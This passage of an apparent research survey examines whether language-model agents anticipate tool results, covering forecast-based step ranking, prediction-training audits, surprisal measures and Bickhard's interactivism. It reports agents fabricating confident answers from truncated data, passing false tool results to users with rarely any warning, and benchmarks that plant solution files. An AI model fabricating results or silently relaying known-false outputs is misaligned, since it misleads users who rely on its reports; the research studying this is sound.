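ANTE has an optional mode that uses forecasts to choose the agent's next step. When the agent abstains or predicts failure, the program samples three alternative steps, each with its own forecast, and ranks them together with the original. A predicted pass earns 3 points, an abstention ("NA") 1 and a predicted failure 0, with one more point if the command is predicted to run without errors. The program runs only the highest-scoring step. This mode raised the share of tasks solved by 1.4, 2.4 and 0.6 percentage points in the three model sizes. It increased the smallest model's token use by 31%, whereas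 making four complete attempts at each task would have more than quadrupled it.

The forecasts in this mode are single words rather than probabilities, so Ge and colleagues add a second term to the bound. Suppose repair A passes 60% of the time and repair B 40%, and the agent knows these rates exactly. If it samples one word for each repair, it will write "fail" for A and "pass" for B in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases and then choose the worse repair.

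The ranking also scores a predicted pass above a predicted failure, even when a failure would be more useful. A script meant to reproduce a bug should fail before the repair, but a correct forecast of that failure earns at most one point, while an edit predicted to run cleanly earns two. In a case study from Django, a step that ran a script ranked first because the agent predicted that the script would pass, which would have meant that the program already rejected web addresses with line breaks. The forecast was wrong, but running the script was still the right choice because its failure revealed the bug, which the agent then fixed. To show that the forecasts help, Ge and colleagues would have to compare their ranking with a random choice among the same four steps.

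The program's ranking, like WebDreamer's, would pass the swap test by design. But Ge and colleagues never change a written forecast to see whether the tool call after it changes, so their experiments don't show whether the agent itself follows its forecasts. The format would make this easy to test, since the forecast comes right before the call and one could change "PASS" to "FAIL" and leave the rest unchanged. However, the agent's reasoning comes before both the forecast and the call, and may already have determined the action.

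### Training on the wrong results

Che and colleagues tested more directly whether agents improve because they learn what their actions do. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 20,000 recorded transitions from ALFWorld, using the method of Yu and colleagues, and varied only the reward:

- *True targets:* the prediction has to resemble the observation that really followed.
- *Mismatched targets:* it has to resemble a real observation that followed some other action in the data.
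- *Random rewards:* a simulated coin toss decides, whatever the model writes.

They then ran each model as an agent 64 times per task. Pass@1 is its success rate in a single attempt, and pass@64 is the share of tasks it solved at least once. In one version of the test, the prompt listed the possible actions at each step, while in the other the agent had to compose them itself. Another language model judged the accuracy of the agents' predictions on 1,200 new transitions. All figures are percentages.

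| Training | Pass@1, with list | Pass@64, with list | Pass@1, no list | Pass@64, no list | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5 | 56.2 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 45.8 |
| True targets | 37.3 | 83.9 | 9.0 | 52.9 | 57.0 |
| Mismatched targets | 34.6 | 83.2 | 14.5 | 70.8 | 27.3 |
| Random rewards | 30.4 | 87.2 | 14.3 | 74.1 | 52.8 |

With the list, training on true targets more than tripled the success rate. But training on mismatched targets produced 89% of that gain, even though it made the model's predictions much worse than before training, and training on random rewards produced 73%. Without the list, the agent trained on true targets did worst of the three trained agents.

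The correct observations may have made agents somewhat more reliable in single attempts with the list, but the advantage over mismatched targets disappears when each agent gets eight attempts per task. Che and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the reward with a teacher model that had seen either the true or a mismatched observation. Pass@1 was 29.3% with true observations and 26.7% with mismatched ones.

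Much of the improvement in prediction wasn't learned from the environment either, since random rewards raised accuracy by seven points and true targets added only about four more. The two conditions therefore differ little in predictive ability in ALFWorld. They differed much more in ScienceWorld, where prediction accuracy was 71.7% with true targets and 33.9% with random rewards. Pass@1 there was 1.7% and 1.3%, respectively, but when agents fail almost every task, it is hard to tell whether prediction helps.

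The mismatched condition also contains information about the environment. Its targets are real ALFWorld observations, so the model can learn which objects exist and how the game's replies are worded, but not which result follows which action. In another test, Che and colleagues computed the rewards as before but shuffled them among the predictions for the same action. This lowered pass@1 from 37.3% to 28.4% with true targets and from 34.6% to 31.7% with mismatched ones. Rewards that depended on what the model wrote therefore worked better than rewards that didn't, even when the target was the wrong result.

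### What the training changed

The largest change was that fewer of the agents' actions failed. The untrained agent's action failed at 63% of steps, for example because it used the wrong format or tried something impossible in the current state. Training with true, mismatched and random rewards reduced this to 19%, 14% and 20%, respectively. Episodes last at most 30 steps, and the untrained agent averaged about 11 successful actions per episode, compared with 19 to 21 for the trained agents. Without the list, 98% of the untrained agent's actions failed, so it could hardly solve anything.

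The trained agents also repeated themselves less, spending 2% to 3% of their steps on the same observations and actions as before, compared with 25% for the untrained agent.

Che and colleagues don't establish why training on predictions has these effects. Practice with the format may be one reason. The prompts for prediction and for acting both require the model to reason between one pair of tags and answer between another. Reinforcement learning can make a model follow this format more consistently, even if the rewards are unrelated to the answer.

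The agents' reasoning changed too. Without the list, the untrained agent mentioned a previously seen object at 7.5% of steps, and the trained agents did so at 28% to 43%. With the list, the untrained agent proposed an action and then dropped it at 6% of steps, compared with 9% to 12% for the trained agents. The second change is less certain because a language model labeled the steps, 300 per agent, and a review confirmed only 40 of the 60 positive labels it checked.

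In one episode, the agent trained on mismatched targets had to heat an apple. It wrote that using the microwave wouldn't work because the apple wasn't inside, considered the stove, and then decided to try the microwave anyway. This heated the apple, so the agent succeeded by acting against its own wrong prediction.

Che and colleagues also compared the models at 710 fixed points in the game. When asked for predictions, the model trained on true targets favored the real next observation over a mismatched one far more strongly than the model trained on mismatched targets did. The difference in log probability was 9.19, a factor of nearly 10,000 in the odds. Yet after reasoning, the two models chose similar actions. Their actions and those of the model trained on random rewards were more like one another than like the untrained model's.

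This is strong evidence that the training changed the agents' simulation ability without changing their actions in the same way, but weaker evidence about what they anticipate while acting. The prediction prompt describes the model as a world model, and the acting prompt doesn't include a request for predictions. A model may learn to give wrong answers to the prediction prompt and still use intact knowledge of the game when it acts.

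### How far the audit's findings apply to ANTE

Generic benefits of training can't explain ANTE's lead in the same way. The audit compares its trained agents with one that had no further training, whereas Ge and colleagues compare ANTE with agents that were also trained on the same tasks with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. ANTE solved more tasks than those agents, even though they had also had the chance to learn the format and stop looping.

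The two methods also differ in what the model learns. In the audit, it learns to reproduce a whole observation and then acts without being asked for a forecast. In ANTE, it learns to forecast one fact that matters to the task, and it writes that forecast whenever it acts. The audit's finding could mean that an agent doesn't use its knowledge of results unless a step in its routine requires it. That would fit GPT-4o's improvement when a program prompted it for predictions.

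But ANTE lacks the audit's main control, which would be another agent trained with the same block and the same number of rewards, but with each forecast scored against the result of a different check. If that agent also reached 57%, the benefit would come from more frequent rewards or from the habit of writing the block. If it did no better than the summary agent, correct forecasts would be the likely reason. The audit itself tests only one small model from 2024. It also appears to use one training run per condition, so a three-point difference between true and mismatched targets could be chance.

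Che and colleagues tried random rewards on a second model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which operates websites from screenshots. On 201 tasks from VisualWebArena, the number it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 70 to 80, and its success rate in single attempts rose from 11.5% to 12.7%. But they didn't train this model on true observations, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning real results would have helped more.

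The choice of model may matter as much as the method. In *WMLLM*, Li, Ran and colleagues (2026) had models design molecules and predict each molecule's properties before an evaluation program measured them. Without extra training, asking for predictions raised Qwen3-8B's best score from 4.09 to 4.15 but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 3.97 to 3.94. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The effect was clearer when Qwen3-8B could use tools and refine its designs over several turns, where predictions raised its best score from 4.07 to 4.33. The full method, which adds reinforcement learning and population-based search, reached 4.39, so most of the improvement came from having the model predict before acting.

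ANTE shows a similar split. Forecasts added almost nothing to the summaries of the 7- and 14-billion-parameter agents, which are based on Qwen2.5, but added 1.8 points for the 32-billion-parameter agent, which is based on Qwen3. Qwen3 models can reason at length before they answer, which may make their forecasts better or easier to use, but size could also explain the difference. Either way, the audit tested prediction training on a model from the family that benefited least from stating predictions in the other two studies.

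Prediction training might also help only later, when the model learns the task itself. Gupta and colleagues found signs of this in *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025), a controlled study of models that solve Rubik's cubes. As Che and colleagues summarize it, training a model to predict the cube's true state made that state easier to decode from the model with probes, and the models with more accurate probes gained more from later reinforcement learning. The audit couldn't detect such an effect because it tested its agents right after prediction training and never trained them to complete tasks.

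The cube is a favorable case because its full state fits in a short description, its rules are exact, and solving it requires a long sequence of moves whose effects depend on one another. The link between decodable states and later gains is also a correlation, so whatever improved the representations may have helped the later training in other ways. Still, the link suggests a useful extension of the audit, which is to give the agents trained with true, mismatched and random rewards the same reinforcement learning on task success and test whether those trained with true rewards then perform better.

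## Do agents notice when a result is not what they expected?

An agent that expected its tests to pass should react to a failure differently from an agent that expected nothing. Researchers can therefore plant odd or wrong results, and agents' reactions may show whether they anticipate results.

An agent may register a mismatch in its hidden states, mention it in its text, or change what it does next, and it can do any of these without the others. Macedo and colleagues (2009), in *Artificial Surprise*, describe a similar sequence in people. An event that conflicts with a person's beliefs interrupts their thinking and makes them examine the event. They may then revise a belief or act differently. The outward signs of surprise don't always appear and are only loosely associated with one another.

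### What surprisal measures

Surprisal measures how unexpected a piece of text is to a language model. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave the text:

surprisal(*x*) = −log *p*(*x*)

Suppose a model has just read a test command and gives "exit 0" (success) a probability of 0.9 and "exit 1" (failure) a probability of 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the surprisal is 0.11 nats for "exit 0" and 2.30 nats for "exit 1". The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is the entropy. Here it is 0.33 nats, and it measures how uncertain the model is before it sees the result.

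A surprisal of 2.30 doesn't show that the agent expected success when it chose the command. A language model assigns a probability to every token it reads, even in a log of someone else's commands. It computes the probability of the result's first token at the token just before it, after the call is complete. The probabilities of later tokens also depend on the part of the result the model has already read. After "No such file", the words "or directory" are unsurprising whatever the model expected when it made the call.

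Surprisal also reveals little about what a model represents. *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) compared language models whose predictions all correlated well with human behaviour in one task, and found very different representations in their hidden states. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi et al., 2022) identifies 18 definitions of surprise, some of which measure the probability that the environment has changed rather than how badly a prediction failed.

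### Three faults in one tool result

Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, measured how surprisal and the choice of the next action respond to different faults. They used Qwen3-8B and a simulated customer-service desk for a shop, where an agent has 16 tools. At one point in each task, the agent looks up an order. The researchers either left the returned record unchanged or planted one of three faults:

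- *Failed call:* an error message replaces the record.
- *False payment method:* the record contains a well-formed identifier that doesn't belong to the customer.
- *False order status:* the record contains a different one of the shop's seven legal statuses.

They calculated the surprisal of each result per token, once with only the tool's description as context (*S*₀) and once with the whole history as well (*S*₁). The difference isolates what the history adds:

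*G* = *S*₁ − *S*₀

In an invented example, the description alone makes all seven statuses equally likely, so each has a surprisal of 1.95. The customer has said the parcel arrived, which raises the probability of "delivered" to 0.8 and lowers its surprisal to 0.22. *G* is −1.72, and a negative value means the history made the result easier to predict. If the history gives the false status "cancelled" a probability of 0.05, its surprisal is 3.00 and *G* is +1.05.

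*G* was negative for all 53 unchanged records. The table shows how the faults changed the measurements in the same tasks.

| Fault | *S*₀ rose | *G* rose | Likeliest next action changed | Rechecking: tasks up minus tasks down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed call | 53 of 53 | 45 of 53 | 15 of 22 | +32 |
| False payment method | 18 of 37 | 30 of 37 | 0 of 16 | +13 |
| False order status | 25 of 46 | 26 of 46 | 6 of 20 | +3 |

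The next-action column excludes tasks where the model was almost certain what to do after the unchanged record. "Rechecking" is the probability that the model uses one of the two tools that reread the shop's current data.

The failed call can be detected from the tool's description alone, without any expectation about this particular order. The false payment method can be detected only when the model has the history. *G* rose in 30 of the 31 tasks where the correct identifier had appeared earlier, and in none of the six where it hadn't. Expecting a string to reappear is a very simple prediction, which the model could make by copying. *G* showed no consistent response to the false status, which often conflicts with the history only in meaning. Averaging over a long record may also hide the effect of a single wrong word.

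A change in the agent's next action doesn't always show that it noticed an unexpected result. Failed calls changed the most likely action, at that step or later, in 28 cases. The new action was a recheck in 16 of them, and 14 of those rechecks repeated the failed lookup. The false status changed the most likely action 15 times, never to a recheck and nine times to an action that alters the shop's data. The agent seems to have believed the false status and acted on it. The false payment method was usually more surprising to the model but didn't change its most likely next action.

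These results come from one small model and one kind of task. Xu and colleagues also replayed a fixed sequence of correct actions instead of letting the model choose, so the experiment can't show what an agent expects when it chooses its own actions.

### Surprise in the hidden states

Researchers calculate surprisal from a model's output probabilities, but a model may also represent surprise internally in a way that affects what it does. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) grouped hidden states of Llama-3.1-70B by the surprisal of the token it had just read. The group averages formed a curve ordered from low to high surprisal. Pushing the hidden states towards the high end made the model less certain about its next token, and pushing them towards the low end made it more certain. They found a similar curve for the model's own entropy, but pushing the hidden states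 along it hardly changed the output.

They also measured how one token changes the model's uncertainty. If *H* is the entropy before the token, *S* its surprisal and Δ*H* the change in entropy afterwards, then approximately

Δ*H* / *H* = *a* · (*S* − *H*) / *H* + β

The fraction on the right compares the result's surprisal with the expected surprisal. For "exit 1" in the example above, it is (2.30 − 0.33) / 0.33, or about 6. In an environment where every result has a surprisal near 2.30, the fraction would be close to zero.

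The sensitivity *a* was similar in the base model, which was trained only to predict text, and in the post-trained model, which was also trained to act as an assistant. Models therefore don't need assistant training to react to surprising text. The constant β was near zero for the base model but strongly negative for the post-trained model in a chat, where the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as expected.

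Post-trained models also reacted differently to text they hadn't written. Each of five models was more certain when continuing its own answers than when continuing another model's, while the base version of Llama showed no such difference. In another test, the researchers asked the model to think of a food, then started its answer for it with "Haggis is". The post-trained model was less certain over the rest of the answer than when the user had asked about haggis. The base model showed the reverse. The post-trained model had apparently planned which food to name before it wrote anything, rather than predicted it.

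When asked, the model could often report that someone else had begun its answer. Replacing what the model had stored at the user's question could switch this report on or off, even after the model had finished the answer. The part of this change along the directions for surprise and entropy did not affect the report. At least in this model, registering surprise and reporting a mismatch depend on different mechanisms.

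Asvin G. and Lindsey didn't test agents, and they point out that an agent's history alternates between its own text and tool outputs. An agent never writes its tool results, so a signal for unfamiliar authorship would appear after both expected and unexpected ones. Greater uncertainty about the next token also may not affect which tool the agent chooses. In the customer-service study, the entropy over possible actions had returned almost exactly to its usual level one step after the faulty result.

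Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, probed hidden states after real tool calls. They gave models arithmetic problems and a tool that runs code, and changed the numbers it returned. Linear probes on three models told false returns from correct ones almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.993 to 1.000. But the researchers had reversed the sign of half the false numbers and multiplied or divided all of them by some factor, which usually turns a whole number into a long decimal. A probe could detect many of these changes from the number's format alone, so the scores don't show that the model compared the result with an expectation.

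They then pushed the hidden states along the direction that separates false from correct returns. This generally made the models use false numbers less often, but only Qwen3-30B clearly gave more correct answers. The strongest push lowered accuracy in all three models even when the tool was correct. It may have made the models less likely to use any of the tool's results, rather than better at detecting false ones.

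### Wrong results that agents pass on

The same study tested whether 14 models repeat false tool results to the user. The tools were a web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and the code tool. When the errors were plausible, the models included the false content in their final answer in 68.0% of cases for search, 40.1% for summaries and 35.5% for code.

These figures overstate the problem, because it is reasonable to trust a search engine about a recent event. Cases where the model answers correctly without a tool are more informative. In these cases, the model still adopted the false result 56.4% of the time for search and 33.5% for code. GPT-5.4-nano solved 93.6% of the arithmetic problems unaided, but adopted the tool's false number on 60.2% of those it could solve. In a smaller search test, four stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, adopted false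 results about half the time.

Many models noticed that something was wrong. Nearly all of them made more calls when the code tool returned false numbers. Full reasoning was available for two Qwen models. In the arithmetic runs where they ended up giving the false number, they mentioned a conflict in their reasoning 88% and 96% of the time, and wrote down the correct value 73% and 64% of the time. Yet across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false content warned the user.

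Six models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers returned by the code tool, but only 1.8% when the user supplied the same outputs. The two conditions differ in other ways, such as whether the model can call the tool again. Still, the gap suggests that the models could often have rejected the tool's false numbers but didn't.

None of this shows that the models had predicted the result. Yang and colleagues analysed the last reasoning before the answer, so a model may have worked out the correct value only after it saw the false one. To distinguish this from prediction, researchers would need to check whether the correct value already appears in the reasoning before the call.

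An agent most needs an expectation of the result when nothing in the result looks wrong. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents with nine kinds of planted fault in tasks that used real files, databases and a local web server. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Across four agents, truncated data led to a confident false answer in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied permission to read a file, agents gave a confident false answer in only 15.3% of runs and reported no result in 78.1%.

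Kaynar and colleagues conclude that agents accept faulty data when they first see it. Their main evidence is that after truncated or garbled results, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because one repeat could itself be a check, and more repeats wouldn't have helped when the tool returned degraded data every time. An agent could have noticed the truncation only if it expected more rows or compared the result with another source. The rate of false answers was also 8.3 percentage points higher when agents couldn't reason before acting, so agents probably do some of the noticing in their written reasoning.

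Other work also finds that agents depend on explicit signs of failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that agents asserted a value they didn't have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure. In *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026), results corrupted without any error message lowered the success rates of three data-analysis agents from 0.92–0.99 to 0.59–0.67. An agent can react to the word "error" without having predicted the result, so only unreported faults test whether it made a prediction.

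### Helpful surprises

Agents can also fail to use an unexpected result that would help them. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested this by placing complete solutions in agents' environments, for example as a file called "solution.sh" in the working directory. On Terminal-Bench, agents saw the file in 79% to 81% of attempts but opened or ran it in only 37% to 50%. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday digital tasks, gpt-oss-120b almost always saw documentation for a command that "returns the complete solution to this task", but used the command in only 0.5% of attempts.

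The agents could have left the solution unused because they suspected a trap or had been trained not to cheat. A language model that judged their reasoning found no case in which an agent suspected a trap and few in which an agent said it preferred its own approach. When gpt-oss-120b left the solution unused on Terminal-Bench, it didn't mention the file in its reasoning in half of the attempts, and mentioned it without following up in another 45%. On SWE-bench Verified, it didn't mention the file in 97% of the attempts in which it left the solution unused. The judge read only text, so the models may have represented the file in their hidden states without mentioning it.

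When the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b, at the moment it saw the file, whether anything it had observed could be relevant, it used the solution in 53% of attempts instead of 37%. It also used the solution more often when it reasoned more, from 11% of attempts at the lowest reasoning setting to 37% at the highest.

Engländer and colleagues suggest that the problem comes from training on expert transcripts, in which tool results nearly always fit the expert's plan, so models learn to look for particular information rather than check for anything out of place. This is plausible but unproven, and three attempts to train models to make that check failed. The experiment also doesn't directly test whether agents forecast results. An agent that lists a directory probably has no definite expectation about its contents, so a strange file may be unexpected without contradicting a prediction.

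### Calls that rest on false assumptions

Some commands can succeed only if the agent is right about its workspace. For example, a command to run "reproduce.py" assumes that the file exists. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent and found 9,595 calls that relied on a false assumption about the workspace, about 8% of all calls. Such calls occurred in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. Missing files and wrong paths accounted for 43% of these calls, and missing Python modules or names for another 42%.

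Here the environment usually returns an explicit error, so the agent can hardly miss the mismatch, but recovery takes time. Agents that later ran a corrected version of the command needed a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens to do so. In 30.3% of the episodes the researchers could trace, the agent never retried, continued for a median of 18 more steps, and failed the task. Failed runs with such mistakes contained an average of 5.3 of them. Like the agents that acted on outdated locks in the file-lock task, these agents often acted on wrong assumptions about the environment.

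These calls may not all be failed forecasts. An agent that wrongly expects the file to exist will write the same command as an agent that expects nothing. Some calls may also be deliberate guesses, since trying a likely path can be quicker than searching for the right one. And the agent often couldn't have known better. In one example, it tried to import "env" from a module that offers only "Env". It could have foreseen the error only if it had seen the module's contents.

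Shan and colleagues also tested how well language models can predict such errors before the call runs. They gave three models a summary of the repository and 2,508 proposed calls, of which 56% rested on a false assumption. The models classified 57% to 62% of the calls correctly, barely better than assuming every call was faulty. The cases were hard because the researchers had collected them by searching for signs of failure. A program that looked up each file and name in the actual workspace was right 82% of the time, so the models may have lacked information more than the ability to reason about it.

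When this program warned agents before a call ran, they corrected at least 95% of the faulty calls, so they could readily use a forecast of failure from an outside source. On 79 tasks affected by such calls, the warnings reduced token use by 11.8%, but the agents solved about as many tasks as they did without them. Without a warning, they would have received an error message soon anyway.

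## Would these anticipations count as representations under interactivism?

Suppose a coding agent changes a date function, writes that the leap-year test should now pass, runs the test, reads that it failed, and revises its edit. People can agree on all these steps and still disagree about whether the agent itself was wrong about something or only produced a sentence that its readers would call wrong.

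The cognitive scientist Mark Bickhard developed interactivism, a theory of representation. In *The interactivist model* (2008), he argues that a system represents its surroundings by anticipating how its interactions with them will go. A system doesn't have to be conscious to represent something in this sense.

### Why a correlation isn't enough

Bickhard rejects the common view that an internal state represents whatever it reliably corresponds to. One of his examples is a detector in a mine that counts neutrinos from the sun. The count varies with nuclear fusion in the sun, and a physicist can use it to learn about fusion, but only because she already knows about neutrinos, fusion and how they are related, which she could not learn from the count alone. A state also corresponds to too many things for correspondence to settle which of them it represents. A brain state caused by a table corresponds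 to the table, but also to the light in front of the eyes and to the manufacture of the table.

A researcher with a probe has the labels that connect a pattern in the hidden states to failed tests, and the agent doesn't. By interactivism's standard, a latent forecast is therefore not yet a representation for the agent, however accurately a probe can decode it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) defends the idea that such models have representations, but it similarly warns that machine-learning researchers use the word so freely that it covers almost any causal step between input and output.

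Interactivism instead sets four conditions:

1. *Indication:* the system indicates which interactions are possible and how they would turn out.
2. *Falsity:* the indication can be false.
3. *Detection:* the system itself can find out that it is false, by interacting.
4. *Stake:* being wrong matters to the system, because its functioning helps to keep it in existence.

### Indicating an outcome

*Robots and Representations* (Bickhard, 1998) explains that a machine would need very little to meet the condition of indication. Suppose a robot's subroutine for some interaction can end in several internal states. The robot needs one pointer to the subroutine and others to the end states it expects. The pointers don't have to represent anything, so the explanation isn't circular. For the same reason, the expected outcomes are states of the robot, not events in the world. The coding agent would therefore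 indicate the state its model enters on reading "1 passed", not the fact that the code works.

A system can use such indications to choose between actions. For example, a frog that sees both a fly and the shadow of a hawk can flick its tongue or jump into the water, and it can decide based on the outcomes indicated for each. This is close to a forecast that covers several options and guides action.

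But Bickhard also describes a more basic form, which he calls minimal representing. A bacterium swims when heading towards more sugar and tumbles when heading towards less. By swimming, it presupposes that swimming helps where it is, which can be false, even though it doesn't compare outcomes. Similarly, a command to run "reproduce.py" presupposes that the file exists, even if the agent's model computed no expectation about it. Minimal representing therefore demands less than the swap test, but the agent must still be internally prepared for one range of results and not another, and the actual result must be able to fall outside that range.

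An ability to predict results only when a researcher asks doesn't meet this condition, because nothing in the agent's ordinary work triggers the prediction. A stated forecast can meet it, since the model rereads the forecast when it processes the result, but only if the forecast then affects what the model does.

### Being wrong

The robot's indication is false if the interaction ends in none of the indicated states. A language model's expectation is harder to call false, because the model gives every possible result some probability. If it gave "failed" a probability of 0.1, one failed test wouldn't show that 0.1 was wrong.

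Surprisal can't supply the missing boundary between expected and unexpected results. The random identifier that Git prints after a commit has a surprisal of about 19 nats, compared with 2.3 for a failure with a probability of 0.1, yet the identifier doesn't violate the agent's expectations. The boundary has to come from a commitment, such as the sentence about the leap-year test, or from the agent's behaviour. For example, a result could count as expected if the agent carries on with its plan after seeing it.

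### Finding out

Bickhard argues that a system can detect errors in its own representations by comparing how it anticipated an interaction would go with how it actually went, since it has access to both. This is his reply to the long-standing sceptical argument that nobody can check their own representations, because doing so would require stepping outside oneself to compare them with the world. He takes the argument seriously because a system that can't detect its errors can't learn from them.

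Under interactivism, representation requires a system's outputs to affect its later inputs through the environment. Bickhard therefore denied in 1998 that neural networks which only classify their inputs have representations of this kind. By the same reasoning, a language model that answers a single question probably lacks them too. The tool loop changes this, because the agent's edit alters the repository and the test result comes back as input. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) also holds that understanding causes requires a loop of observing, planning and acting, but not a body. Bickhard's theory doesn't require a human body either, because he frames it for physical systems in general, as *Artificial Intelligence and the Body* points out.

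A revision within the same episode seems to be enough to meet Bickhard's condition. He says a detected error can guide the system's strategy or guide learning, and revising the edit uses the error to guide strategy. The model's weights don't change, so it may make the same mistake in a later episode, but his condition allows that.

However, the revision alone doesn't show that the agent detected an error of its own. An agent that follows the rule "if a test fails, edit again" would do the same without having expected anything. The difference appears only when the same result meets different expectations:

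| The agent expected | Test fails | Test passes |
|---|---|---|
| a failure, to reproduce the bug | Start the repair | Check the test |
| a pass, after the repair | Revise the edit | Finish |

Even this pattern isn't conclusive, because an agent could follow one rule before a repair and another after it. Studies that plant false tool results are inconclusive for a similar reason, since a model may work out the correct value only after it sees the false one.

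### Having something at stake

The idea of a stake comes from thermodynamics. A rock left alone can last for billions of years, but a candle flame exists only as long as it stays far from equilibrium with its surroundings. It helps maintain that state by melting wax and drawing in oxygen. The bacterium also changes what it does when conditions change. For Bickhard, an activity serves a function when it helps a far-from-equilibrium system continue to exist, and it can fail to do so. Where no system's existence is at stake in this way, he thinks, success and failure exist only for an observer.

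The most obvious candidate for this role in a coding agent is the computer it runs on. But according to Emerj's *A Robot Without a Body is Not Up for Thought*, an account of an interview with Bickhard, even a robot that recharges its own battery does not qualify, because most of its parts, like the rock, last without upkeep. The same is true of the model's weights, which can sit on an unpowered disk for years and then run as before.

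The episode is a better candidate, because it is a process that stops if nothing keeps it going. But the agent's success usually ends the episode rather than sustaining it. When the tests pass, the agent writes its final answer and the loop stops, whereas a failure leads to more turns.

Developers also keep models that do well and retire ones that don't, so success may help keep a model in use, but it is the developers who maintain it. Bickhard distinguishes processes that contribute to their own stability from chemical processes that stay far from equilibrium only because pumps keep supplying a vat.

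The stronger objection to counting these anticipations as representations is that nothing an ordinary coding agent does helps to keep it in existence. It would be unfair to object only that one failed test doesn't endanger the agent, because few human mistakes are dangerous either. An agent that had to earn the money for its own computing would come closer to sustaining itself. *Dr. Mark Bickhard* (Faggella, 2015) quotes Bickhard as saying that computers "simply aren't normative", but that future robots "might have a stake in the world".

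### Agency and metabolism

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) argue that language models are not autonomous agents. In their view, an agent must sustain itself as an individual, its norms must arise from that process, and it must be the source of its interactions with the environment. A language model depends on people to build and run it. It doesn't risk falling apart if it acts badly, and the loss function that shaped it was imposed from outside the model. They also find it hard to say what the agent would be: the text being processed, the network that processes it, or the hardware.

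Tools, memory and planning bring an agent somewhat closer to meeting the requirement that it be the source of its interactions, because it then partly writes the text that drives its next step. But Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that it still lacks individuality and norms of its own.

They support this conclusion with the claim that language models never realise their mistakes unless someone prompts them. That is doubtful for current agents. An agent can notice the failed leap-year test without anyone pointing it out, although one could call the test output a prompt. Models trained to reason, such as the Qwen simulator, also correct themselves partway through. Barandiaran and Almendros attribute the orderly behaviour of reasoning models to training, which gives the text the structure of purposeful work without giving the models a purpose. Their case then depends on self-maintenance, whether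 or not models notice their own mistakes.

They also extend self-maintenance beyond metabolism to habits, though. They argue that habits in animals and people form a network that sustains itself through use and generates its own norms. A language-model agent that kept rewriting its own notes and skills would resemble such a network more than an agent that starts every episode unchanged would.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) sets a stricter requirement, that a system build and repair its own predictive model, as a living cell does through its metabolism. The paper is about consciousness, but its argument, which combines Bickhard's theory with the work of the mathematical biologists Robert Rosen and Aloisius Louie, also applies to agents. It accepts that an economy or an AI network can have a predictive model and so be anticipatory, but an AI system needs outsiders to build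 and repair that model. It cites a proof by Louie that this kind of self-production is all or nothing, so a machine can't approach it by gaining more components. On this view, the coding agent could anticipate the test result and still have nothing at stake in being right.

Bishop and Nasuto take Bickhard to mean that a representation is correct if acting on it helps to maintain the system, and incorrect if it doesn't. This rule gives odd results. Suppose an animal eats some berries because it expects them to taste sweet, and they do, but they poison it. The rule counts the expectation as incorrect even though it came true. Likewise, an agent that expects a test to fail is right when the test fails, whether or not this helps anyone. The account is more plausible if self-maintenance determines which systems can be wrong, and the anticipated course of the interaction determines what they are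 wrong about. Bickhard's text allows this reading, since he also calls an anticipation false when the interaction doesn't proceed as anticipated.

### Can training or a task set the standard?

A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, can instead look for the standard of error in learning, following the philosopher Fred Dretske. As Bickhard presents Dretske's view, an internal state comes to cause a behaviour because it indicates a condition on which the behaviour's success depends. Indicating that condition is then the state's function, and the state is in error when it occurs and the condition is absent.

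This fits a trained coding agent well. Suppose a hidden state makes the agent finish instead of editing further. Reinforcement learning would strengthen this link if the state usually occurred when the edit was correct. If the state occurs after the faulty leap-year edit, the agent is wrong by a standard that its own training established.

Whether training works this way is an empirical question. In the audit by Che and colleagues, agents trained to predict the wrong results improved nearly as much as those trained to predict the right ones. Training can therefore lead a state to influence action for reasons other than what the state indicates.

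Bickhard would probably answer with his criticism of Dretske and of Ruth Millikan, who bases function on evolutionary history. He discusses a lion that springs into existence and matches a lion in the zoo molecule for molecule. On a historical account, the new lion's organs have no functions, even though the difference in history doesn't affect how either animal works now. Similarly, a file of random numbers could happen to match the agent's trained weights. Both models would react identically to the failed test, but on a historical account only the trained one could be wrong about it. Bickhard adds that a system has no access to its own history, so it can't use it to detect an error.

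Training compares predictions with reality. *Predictive Minds* (2023) likens training to perception, because both adjust a model to reduce its prediction errors. But the training algorithm makes this comparison, and it no longer runs when the agent reads the test result.

The user's task provides a better standard than training, because the instruction to make the tests pass is in the agent's history, where the model can compare each result with it. Bickhard also answers this, with the example of a toy car that a grooved card steers through a maze. The same card would be wrong if the aim were to hit a wall, and nothing in the car determines which aim is right. He would probably say that the user likewise decides what counts as success for the coding agent.

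The comparison with the car is imperfect because the agent acts differently when its instructions change, while the car works the same way whatever the aim. People also take on goals from employers and still make mistakes of their own. Bickhard could reply that an employer's goals can come to matter to an employee because she already has a stake in life. That reply would return the disagreement to self-maintenance.

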